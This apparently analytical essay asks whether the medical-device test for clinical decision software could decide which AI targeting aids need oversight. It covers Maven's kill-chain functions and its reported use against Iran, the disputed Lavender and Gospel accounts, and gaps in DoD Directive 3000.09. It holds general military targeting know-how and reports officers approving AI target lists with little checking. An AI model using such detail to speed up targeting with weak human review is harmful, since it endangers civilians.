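# Using medical software rules to decide when AI targeting aids need oversight

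## Recommendations, decisions and the two sets of rules

AI targeting aids are programs that help armed forces find, identify, rank or propose targets, or match weapons to them, while a person makes the formal decision to attack. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has detailed rules for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, but software that only recommends can fall outside those rules. American medical device law, by contrast, exempts software that advises clinicians only if, among other conditions, the clinician can examine the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on the program. The question is whether this test, or something like it, would be a good way to decide which targeting aids need oversight.

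In a hypothetical operations center, a program compares satellite images, phone records and intercepted messages, then puts one building at the top of an officer's list. The entry includes a label ("command post"), a confidence score and a suggested bomb. The officer has two minutes to decide, with a dozen more entries waiting. The officer sees nothing wrong on the screen and approves the strike, and an aircraft carries it out.

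The strike would not have happened without the officer's approval, and the Pentagon's position is that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, an official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, June 2026). But the program had already determined which of several thousand buildings the officer would see, in what order, and with what evidence beside them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, makes the same point about software that ranks targets, which influences what its users see and what they attend to.

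The word "approved" does not indicate how much the officer added. An officer who opened the images, noticed a playground and asked for another look would have exercised some judgment, while one who read only a label and a score would mostly have just declined to object. Labels can be wrong. Early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not report that software nominated the school, so the strike is not evidence against targeting aids themselves, but it suggests what an approver working from the label alone would miss.

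### Where software recommends and where it acts

US forces commonly break an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Military writers call this sequence the kill chain. Software can help with every step, sometimes by advising a person and sometimes by carrying out the step itself.

| Step | What happens | What software can recommend | What software can do itself |
|---|---|---|---|
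| Find | Sensors or analysts detect a possible target | A building, vehicle or person worth a closer look | Search images and signals without pause |
| Fix | Staff establish what it is and where | An identity and a position | Calculate coordinates from several sensors |
| Track | Staff keep it under watch | An alert that the target has moved or arrived somewhere | Keep a camera or radar on it |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon, estimate harm to civilians and check the law; a commander approves or refuses | A ranking, a weapon, a damage estimate | Choose the target, if commanders let it |
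| Engage | A weapon strikes | The moment to fire | Fire the weapon or steer it |
| Assess | Staff judge the result | A damage estimate or a second strike | Update the list of targets |

Errors from automation in the first three steps carry into the later ones, even though the automation looks harmless because automatically tracking a truck by radar destroys nothing. If the program misidentifies the building at "fix", the officer at "target" receives the wrong identification and may have no separate source to check it against.

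Blanchard and Bruun use a coarser cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. They confine autonomous weapons to the third phase but find uses for advisory software in all four, although they regard help with the overarching goals as more an aspiration than a current practice. They also distinguish how the two kinds of system lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by advisory software leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Because that person is the safeguard, Blanchard and Bruun conclude that efforts to reduce the risk from advisory software must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

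### Support, autonomy and the loop

Decision support is software that gives a person information or recommendations for a decision that person formally makes. It may describe (flag a vehicle in a video), predict (forecast where enemy troops will move) or prescribe (propose a course of action). Both modern AI and older programs built from hand-written rules can do this. A targeting aid is decision support for the work listed in the table. A nomination is a target put forward for a person to approve or reject.

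The Pentagon defines autonomy by who selects and engages the target, not by how sophisticated the machine is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and note that it covers purely mechanical devices as well as the most advanced AI, both transparent and opaque systems, and even landmines. A United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed in 2026 on a definition that largely follows the Pentagon's. Lundgren and Wood object that such definitions are too broad. For targeting aids, the definitions have the opposite problem, because even a program whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct falls outside them as long as somebody else selects the target.

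Much of the public argument uses a different vocabulary. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With neither arrangement, the human is "out of the loop". The same machine can move between these categories, because its category depends on settings and orders at least as much as on engineering. In the Patriot air-defense missile system's manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage. In its "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target it has selected. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said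 in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on each target.

The officer with two minutes is in the loop, but this establishes only the officer's place in the sequence, not what the officer knew or had time to find out. The Defense Department official who spoke to NOTUS said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This overstates the written policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not prohibit autonomous weapons. As the Congressional Research Service points out, human judgment in this sense does not mean manual control of the weapon. As a description of practice, the official's statement could be true even if the officer approved everything.

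That officer may be prone to automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can turn the human into a passive approver of recommendations. If that happened often, the main safeguard on advisory software would be weakest where the rules depend on it. Experiments are needed to find out how often it happens and under what conditions.

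Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the Pentagon's definition should cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons. They reason that the lethal decision is increasingly made in that software, while officials still picture a drone or a missile. But they keep the test of selecting and engaging targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so their definition would still exclude a program whose nominations an officer approves, however quickly. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders falls under the existing policy.

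### What the two sets of rules are

Oversight here means testing and approval before use, by someone who can refuse, and monitoring afterwards. The officer's approval of a strike does not count, because it applies to that strike and not to the tool. A development team's test of its own product does not count either if nobody can keep the product out of service after a bad result.

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the safety and effectiveness of medical devices. Its authority over software covers only functions that meet the statutory definition of a "device". The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the rules that apply to devices. Makers of every device must register, follow quality-management rules and report adverse events. Review before sale depends on the device's risk class. The FDA has authorized roughly 1,450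 AI-enabled devices since 1995. Most are in the middle class and reached the market when the FDA agreed that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. High-risk devices need clinical evidence of their own. A maker that later changes its software may need another review, unless the change follows a plan the FDA has already accepted. Device status therefore brings real scrutiny, but usually well short of a clinical trial.

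The Pentagon's counterpart is a directive, which is an internal order. The Department of Defense's *DoDD Standards*, a drafting guide archived in 2013, reserved directives for subjects that need direct oversight by the Secretary of Defense or the deputy, and confined them to setting policy, assigning responsibilities and delegating authority within the department. For targeting, the relevant one is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the whole department, including the military services and combatant commands. It requires top officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, when they must also verify that a monitoring regime is in place. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

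The executive branch can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress. The first version of this one dates from 2012. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, attributed its timing to an internal rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's newer title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue an update, with a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no new text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 version is still the one to read.

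Congress has a limited role. By law, the secretary must tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons for it, and the department must report waivers. A Senate defense bill that NOTUS described in June 2026 would write some of the directive's testing requirements for fully autonomous weapons into law. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the planning incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the bill does not define.

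### Why medicine

Doctors and targeting officers are both trained professionals who answer for the decisions they make with software, and both may have to decide quickly and with incomplete information. In both fields, a wrong recommendation can kill someone who never saw it, and the software's maker can respond to any complaint by saying that a human made the decision.

For medicine, Congress accepted that reply only in part. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including support for clinicians that meets four criteria. One criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so a signature at the end is not enough. The statute therefore sets out when advice to a professional stops being mere support, which the directive does not do. The FDA has some room to interpret the criteria, though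 it cannot repeal them, and the Congressional Research Service describes the agency's recent guidance on such software as somewhat deregulatory.

No published work appears to compare the two rules, so the comparison here rests on reasoning from their texts. It calls for some caution because Congress wrote the medical criteria with patients and commercial software makers in mind. A test that suits a hospital may fail in a war, where an enemy is trying to deceive the software and the person the decision harms has not consented.

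Still, the two rules set different tests for the same event. Suppose the officer's program were clinical and the top entry on its list were a patient with a suspected stroke. Under the medical statute, it would matter whether the doctor could see why the program had flagged this patient and could check its reasons against the scan. Under the directive, it matters whether an operator selected the building, and on an ordinary reading the officer's approval counts as selecting it.

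## What AI targeting aids do and how they have been used

How much an officer's approval adds depends on how much the software has already done. The best-documented AI targeting aid is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find targets, choose weapons for them and send the orders to fire. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir took over shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

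*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is the fullest public account of Maven. It relies on Palantir's unpublished documentation, Pentagon demonstrations, press reports and the interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Many of the people behind this material built, bought or used Maven. Their evidence is good on what the system can do but weaker on how carefully its users check it in a war.

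### From sensor to weapon

In a 2020 exercise at an Army base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, who were also studying satellite images, confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a wheeled rocket launcher. The technology was still immature. The corps's first test of Maven, in August of that year, did not go especially well, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note in *Beyond Targeting* (2026).

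The current system uses far more data. Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, along with commanders' knowledge of friendly forces and civilian populations in the area. By Manson's count, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since.

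In the next step, detection, computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognize objects in pictures, search the satellite and drone feeds, label possible targets and put a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. Analysts then confirm or correct the labels. The military automates this first look because there are too many images for analysts to search themselves. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Analysts who review the boxes can reject a false one, but with so many images, no one may ever notice a playground that the models did not mark.

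The models' accuracy also varies with conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Human supervision worked in this case, but it depended on users who knew what good output looked like and could reach engineers.

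Maven then shows the detections on one map alongside other data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Combining sources helps most when they are independent, as when a radio signal and a photograph point to the same spot. It helps much less when one database has copied an old label from another, because the two then match on screen even though nobody has checked the label.

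Several steps come between a box on the map and a decision to attack. In the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, known as Scarlet Dragon, staff identify and locate possible targets, narrow them to those they may lawfully attack, rank them and assign them to firing units. Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could carry out a strike, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. In the workflow Probasco describes, the chain of command must approve the request.

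After that approval, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain, Maven automatically sends the target information and fire orders to artillery units. Whether this makes Maven part of a weapon system depends on the wording of the directive. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes an error-prone step but also a chance for someone to look at the target again. Sensors then show the result, and staff can store their damage assessments in the same system.

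A person can step in at the label, the choice of target, the choice of weapon and the final approval. The public material does not make clear how many people this involves. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a single user appears to select the target, compare the weapons and order the strike. In Probasco's account, a request moves up a chain of command. Both accounts could be accurate for different units, but the two arrangements offer very different protection against a mistake.

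Large language models, which answer questions and draft plans in ordinary language, are a later addition. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. A 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features showed an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield, receiving proposed courses of action and advancing parts of the plan from the same screen. An unnamed agency official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS gives no measurements to support either number.

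### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted evidence for Maven's value is a comparison of staff sizes. Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 for the 2003 cell.

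This comparison measured the number of people needed to reach a given level of output, which the summary of CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes as "artillery firing efficiency". The corps reached that level in exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets, while the 2003 cell did so in a war. The date is uncertain because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the result in 2022, while CSIS puts it in the exercises of 2023–2024. Probasco chose not to publish operational details of Maven, and the study does not break "performance" down into its parts.

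The staffing result is still impressive, but it includes no error rate, no estimate of civilian harm and no measure of how well anyone examined a target. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but neither the staffing comparison nor any other measurement it offers supports that. Much of the saving in staff presumably came from people who had been moving data between systems, though some may have come from people who would have spotted a mistake. Army leaders want to go further and make a thousand decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target.

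The result is well known, but it covers only artillery fire. Air strikes are considerably harder to plan because staff must match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew, refueling and often an escort. The standard planning cycle takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found various digital tools that help with parts of this process, but none that appeared to manage all of it. They write that AI could bring a saving on the scale of "20 do the work of 2,000" to air planning, not that it already has.

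### Maven in the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. The Pentagon's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that US forces struck about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, or about 460 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a conference in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). James Mazol, another senior official, said at the conference that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000.

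Maven's use in the campaign is therefore confirmed on the record by the official responsible for it, but its exact contribution is unconfirmed. "Helped" could describe a program that nominated a target, or one that only displayed a target that analysts had chosen years earlier. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) is more specific, reporting that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

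According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. The number of strikes is easier to accept than the claim that Maven explains it, because a first-day total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how many targets planners prepared before the war. CSIS does not separate these factors from the effect of the software.

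Officials have said much less about quality. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran. The mistaken strike on the girls' school in Minab came on the first day of the campaign and killed more than 170 people, most of them students, by Klare's account. It is unclear from the official statements about Maven whether it played any part in the strike.

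One outside investigation, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), examined civilian harm during early experiments with Maven in Somalia, an earlier and smaller campaign. The investigation, published by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, found no evidence that AI had reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose after US forces introduced the software. This doesn't show that the software caused the increase, since much else can change during a campaign, and today's Maven is a different product. But it is a reason not to assume that targeting is safer because it is faster and uses more data.

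The role of commercial language models is even less clear. According to CSIS, Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, powered Maven's language functions until the spring of 2026. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude, suggested targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed this account. Reuters relied on a single source for its report that the military used Claude in the strikes, and Claude's exact function remains classified, according to HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict*. Analysts at The Soufan Center (2026) thought it "highly likely" that Claude had helped detect patterns and provide guidance, but they inferred this from how Palantir's products fit together.

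Even Anthropic may not know how the military uses its model. In a lawsuit between the company and the Pentagon, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among the undisputed facts that Anthropic has no direct view of that use. The company also has no technical means of enforcing the limits in its contract.

The lawsuit was about those limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in early March 2026 by designating the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defense contracts. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic has asked that court for a rehearing,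 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Like the directive, the restriction on warfare is aimed at autonomy. Taken literally, it would not stop Claude from proposing a target that a person then approves. But the parties may not have read it that way. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation.

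### Lavender and the Gospel

The main gap in the public record on Maven is how its users behave. Anonymous sources have made detailed claims about how people used two Israeli systems, but the Israeli military rejects much of what those claims imply. The two systems are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which marks buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people.

The main source on Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Common Dreams reported that Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had first-hand involvement with AI that generated targets. Nover recounts in *Israel’s lethal AI* that The Guardian published related accounts, including that Lavender had identified 37,000 people as potential targets.

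According to Abraham's sources, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". That officer reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). Such a check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to an armed group.

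The same sources said that the army knew Lavender made errors in about 10 percent of cases. That figure apparently comes from the military's own testing. Ynetnews reported that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that 90 percent were accurate, after which the army approved the system for extensive use. If the sample was representative, and if the figure of 37,000 refers to the same kind of output, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

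That estimate depends on how the unit defined a militant and on whether its checkers were right. It came from a sample of people Lavender had marked, so it does not measure how many militants Lavender missed. The list's error rate also differs from the share of deaths that were mistakes, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list and a bomb aimed at a correctly identified militant can kill other people in the building.

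The claims about the Gospel are less detailed. The Conversation noted that an earlier +972 report described it as generating targets "almost automatically". The 10 percent figure does not apply to it. Abraham also reported on a third system, "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the military when people Lavender had identified returned home, often to their families. If that account is right, software helped determine when strikes took place as well as whom they targeted.

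The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. According to The Washington Times (2024), it said that information systems are merely tools for analysts, who have orders to examine each target independently and verify that an attack is permissible. The IDF also maintained that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives, and takes precautions.

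Both sides accept that Lavender exists and that it processes intelligence about suspected militants. Some of their claims that seem to conflict could both be true. A database that combines sources could well produce a score for each person, and officers who were ordered to examine every target could have spent 20 seconds on each. But the two accounts conflict on two points that matter for oversight. Abraham's sources said that the software picked people out and that no thorough check was required, while the military says that it does not use AI in that way and that an independent examination is mandatory.

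*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, points out that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch (2024) nevertheless concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and risked leading Israeli forces to violate the laws of war. It is safest to treat the six insiders' accounts as serious evidence of how some officers used Lavender, and the 10 percent and 20 seconds as reported figures rather than established averages.

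### Five test cases

Maven's functions range from displaying a map to sending a fire order, and the facts about Lavender are disputed. Five hypothetical systems, each with one main function, are therefore a better basis for comparing the military and medical rules.

| Case | What the software does | What a person does | Closest real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: map | Displays reports that people have filed, with their time and place; does not label, rank or suggest anything | Reads the reports and decides what is a target | Maven's shared map without its AI detections |
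| B: image detector | Draws a box around possible military vehicles in drone or satellite images | An analyst confirms or rejects each box and decides whether to pass it on | Maven's computer vision |
| C: ranker of people | Scores people by patterns in their communications data and nominates the highest scorers | An officer approves or rejects each person as a target | Lavender, as Abraham's sources describe it |
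| D: language-model planner | Reads reports and detections, then proposes targets, a weapon for each and the time to strike | A commander accepts, changes or rejects the plan | Palantir's 2023 demonstration, extended to timing |
| E: missile defense | Identifies incoming missiles and fires at them unless the operator intervenes | An operator switches on the automatic mode, watches and can stop it | Patriot in its "auto-fire" mode |

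Case A is at the low end of the range because people write the reports and the software does not interpret them. Case E is at the high end and is not a targeting aid, because no one approves the individual shot. Its technology has also been in use the longest of the five. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system could fire this way in the 1980s, using expert systems, an early form of AI. A system's place in the table therefore has little to do with its age or sophistication.

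In cases B, C and D, a person always stands between the output and an attack. Case C is hypothetical, so it does not depend on whether the reports on Lavender are accurate. Case D goes beyond anything officials have confirmed about Claude, but each of its parts has a counterpart in a published demonstration or a press report. The table specifies what each program does and what its user formally decides. It does not specify how much time the user has or how much of the underlying evidence appears on the screen, because a commander can change the time and a designer can change the display without changing the program's function.

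## How the Pentagon's directive separates support from autonomy

The Department of Defense's directive treats each of the five cases according to whether the program belongs to a weapon system and who selects the target. The officer's time and the evidence on the officer's screen don't affect either of these. Most of the 2023 text assigns duties to particular officials. It separates support from autonomy through a few glossary definitions and one item in a list of exclusions.

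### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised systems, which work by themselves but let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Case E, the missile defense system, is one of these. A weapon therefore falls outside the autonomous category only if a person chooses the target beforehand, and the ability to veto an engagement is not enough.

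A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under this definition, the weapon may by itself acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and steer itself during the final approach. The operator must keep control of the decision to select targets. A weapon can therefore perform most steps in the kill chain and remain semi-autonomous.

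The directive's list has a small gap. It includes prioritizing targets that an operator has already selected, but not ranking candidates before selection, as a targeting aid does. The list is expressly open-ended, so ranking candidates is probably allowed too, but that ranking influences which buildings an officer looks at in the first place.

The distinction between support and autonomy depends heavily on the word "select". The glossary defines target selection as the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". Under that definition, software that labels a building a command post and proposes a bomb for it has arguably selected a target. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon avoids this result by using the word "potential", so that the software identifies potential targets and the operator makes one of them a target. The glossary sets no minimum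 of time, evidence or understanding for the operator's step, so an officer who reads a label and presses a button has selected the building just as fully as one who studied the images for an hour.

The directive also defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend them to do. A drone that could find and attack targets on its own, but that its operators use only against targets they have picked, seems to fit both definitions. The directive uses intention to decide whether such a weapon needs senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if nobody intends it to operate autonomously in any mode, but commanders need approval before later using or modifying it in a way that would have required review.

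The directive's approach works reasonably well for a drone with a switch for autonomous operation. With a targeting aid, the equivalent change happens when officers stop checking the recommendations they approve. This can happen without anyone flipping a switch or modifying the program, and the program's status under the directive stays the same.

An operator can also select a "specific target group", which the glossary limits to a discrete group such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The text rules out general classes of target, and even a specific type such as one model of tank. Just Security nevertheless treats it as unsettled whether a broad class like "any armored vehicle" might qualify, though it infers from the examples that it might not. Its question about how long a group remains the same group is better founded. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation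 that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have since scattered. The glossary does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

The rule has an odd consequence for case C, the program that scores people. If an officer gave a weapon a general instruction to attack everyone with a score above 80, the officer would have chosen a class and so would not have selected the targets. If the officer instead opened a list of the 50 people with those scores and approved them all with one click, that would probably count as selecting 50 individuals, even if the officer had read none of the names.

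### Senior review, ordinary duties or neither

Senior review requires three officials to approve a weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The first three are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first round, the officials verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. By the second round, the developers must have moved beyond plans and demonstrated the interfaces and training. They must also have shown that they can reprogram the system quickly enough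 to correct unintended behavior.

An approved weapon must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but as worded, the waiver does not lift the testing duties elsewhere in the directive.

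The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against time-critical attacks or attacks in overwhelming numbers, when a person could not respond to each threat in time. It further exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. All the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only materiel targets, meaning equipment, so an autonomous weapon built to attack people would not qualify for any of them.

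A weapon exempt from senior review must still meet substantial requirements. The service that owns it must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it, and test it again after changes. Lawyers must review its acquisition and any modification. The service must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do. The interface must be understandable to a trained operator, show the system's status, and make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. The program must also document why the weapon needs no senior review, before formal development and again before fielding.

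Another requirement in the directive comes close to the medical rule. The technology and data behind a weapon must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", in proportion to the harm a mistake could cause. But the relevant personnel could be engineers or testers, so the requirement does not guarantee that the officer who approves a strike can examine why the software proposed it.

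Paragraph 1.1.b(7), at the start of the directive, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and neighboring items exclude unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and mines. The directive refers readers to the department's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". The dictionary has long defined it as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, materials, services, personnel and means of delivery that they need to be self-sufficient. A ship's fire-control computer easily meets this definition, but it is much less clear whether the definition includes a program that serves dozens of different weapons and is part of none of them.

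Software outside the directive is still subject to other rules. The law of war binds the officer who approves a strike with its help. The department's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive, refer to "the DoD's AI capabilities" in general and call for testing within defined uses. However, the directive's own duties do not apply to such software, and its developers do not have to record why it falls outside, because the documentation rule covers weapons that skip senior review but not software that someone has decided is not a weapon.

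### Cases B and C on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. It starts from a proposal to develop or field an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, so anyone using it must already have decided that the product is such a system. The first box combines two grounds for skipping the review: an earlier approval that still applies, or an intention to use the weapon only semi-autonomously. If either ground is met, the proposal goes straight to the ordinary acquisition process. Otherwise, it needs senior review unless a defensive or non-lethal exemption applies.

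Suppose the image detector in case B is built into an armed drone. The software marks objects in the drone's video, the operator confirms one, and the drone fires a missile at it. The answer at the first box is yes, so there is no senior review. But because the detector is part of a weapon, the service has to test it against decoys and in realistic conditions, which should include the kind of weather change that degraded the algorithm in Probasco's account.

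The same detector could also run on an analyst's workstation, where it searches satellite images and the analyst forwards confirmed detections to a targeting staff. On an ordinary reading, this setup is not a weapon system, so the flow chart does not apply. If the detector mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the same strike can follow whether or not the detector is part of a weapon system, but the directive requires testing for that mistake only when it is.

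Case C could be part of a weapon if the program passed names and locations to armed drones and an officer approved each person before a drone attacked. The answer at the first box would again be yes, even though the targets are people and the program found them through patterns in their communications. If case C is instead separate software that gives an officer a list, the directive doesn't cover it. Neither version reaches senior review. That would happen only if someone removed the officer's approval and let the drones attack whoever scored highest.

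| Arrangement | Status under the directive | Senior review? | Testing, legal review and interface duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in an armed drone; operator approves each target | Semi-autonomous weapon system | No | Yes |
| B as separate analysis software | Outside, if not part of a weapon system | No | No |
| C linked to armed drones; officer approves each person | Semi-autonomous weapon system | No | Yes |
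| C as separate software | Outside, if not part of a weapon system | No | No |
| B or C linked to armed drones that attack without approval | Autonomous weapon system | Yes | Yes |
| E defending a base against missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, exempt | No | Yes |

The directive imposes more requirements on the system in Case E, which has fired without individual approval since the 1980s, than on a stand-alone program that proposes people to kill. One defense of this difference is Blanchard and Bruun's point that advice harms nobody until someone acts on it. But that defense depends on how well the officer checks the list, and the directive does not regulate that check when the list comes from separate software.

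The directive's stated purpose also fits targeting aids poorly. Its guidelines aim to minimize failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which the glossary defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. A drone that veers off course and hits a school fits this definition. But if software labels the school a command post and an officer approves the strike, the drone hits the building the officer chose. The definition might still cover this strike, since the officer arguably intended to hit a command post and not a school. But most of the safeguards, from time limits on engagements to controls for switching functions off, are meant to make a weapon do what its operator wants, so they do little when software has misinformed the operator.

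### Is Maven a weapon system?

Maven's status matters in practice because of where the exclusion falls. The Pentagon has long maintained that Maven is not a weapon, according to Hvylya's summary of an investigation by Katrina Manson for WIRED. Palantir officials argued that clicking a button to send coordinates to a fighter jet does not release a munition. Manson put the question to General Christopher Donahue, a four-star Army commander, who replied, "Oh, absolutely." He added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

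Emelia Probasco, whose study of Maven supplied the comparison of 20 people with 2,000, agreed with Donahue. She is a former Navy fire control officer who had authority to launch Tomahawk cruise missiles. She contrasted Maven, which had no formal training program after more than five years of operation, with older automated weapons, whose operators spent weeks in dedicated schools learning how their systems could fail. The Army began to work Maven into training in March 2026. An unnamed defense expert called the line between sending coordinates to a weapon and firing it "a distinction without a difference".

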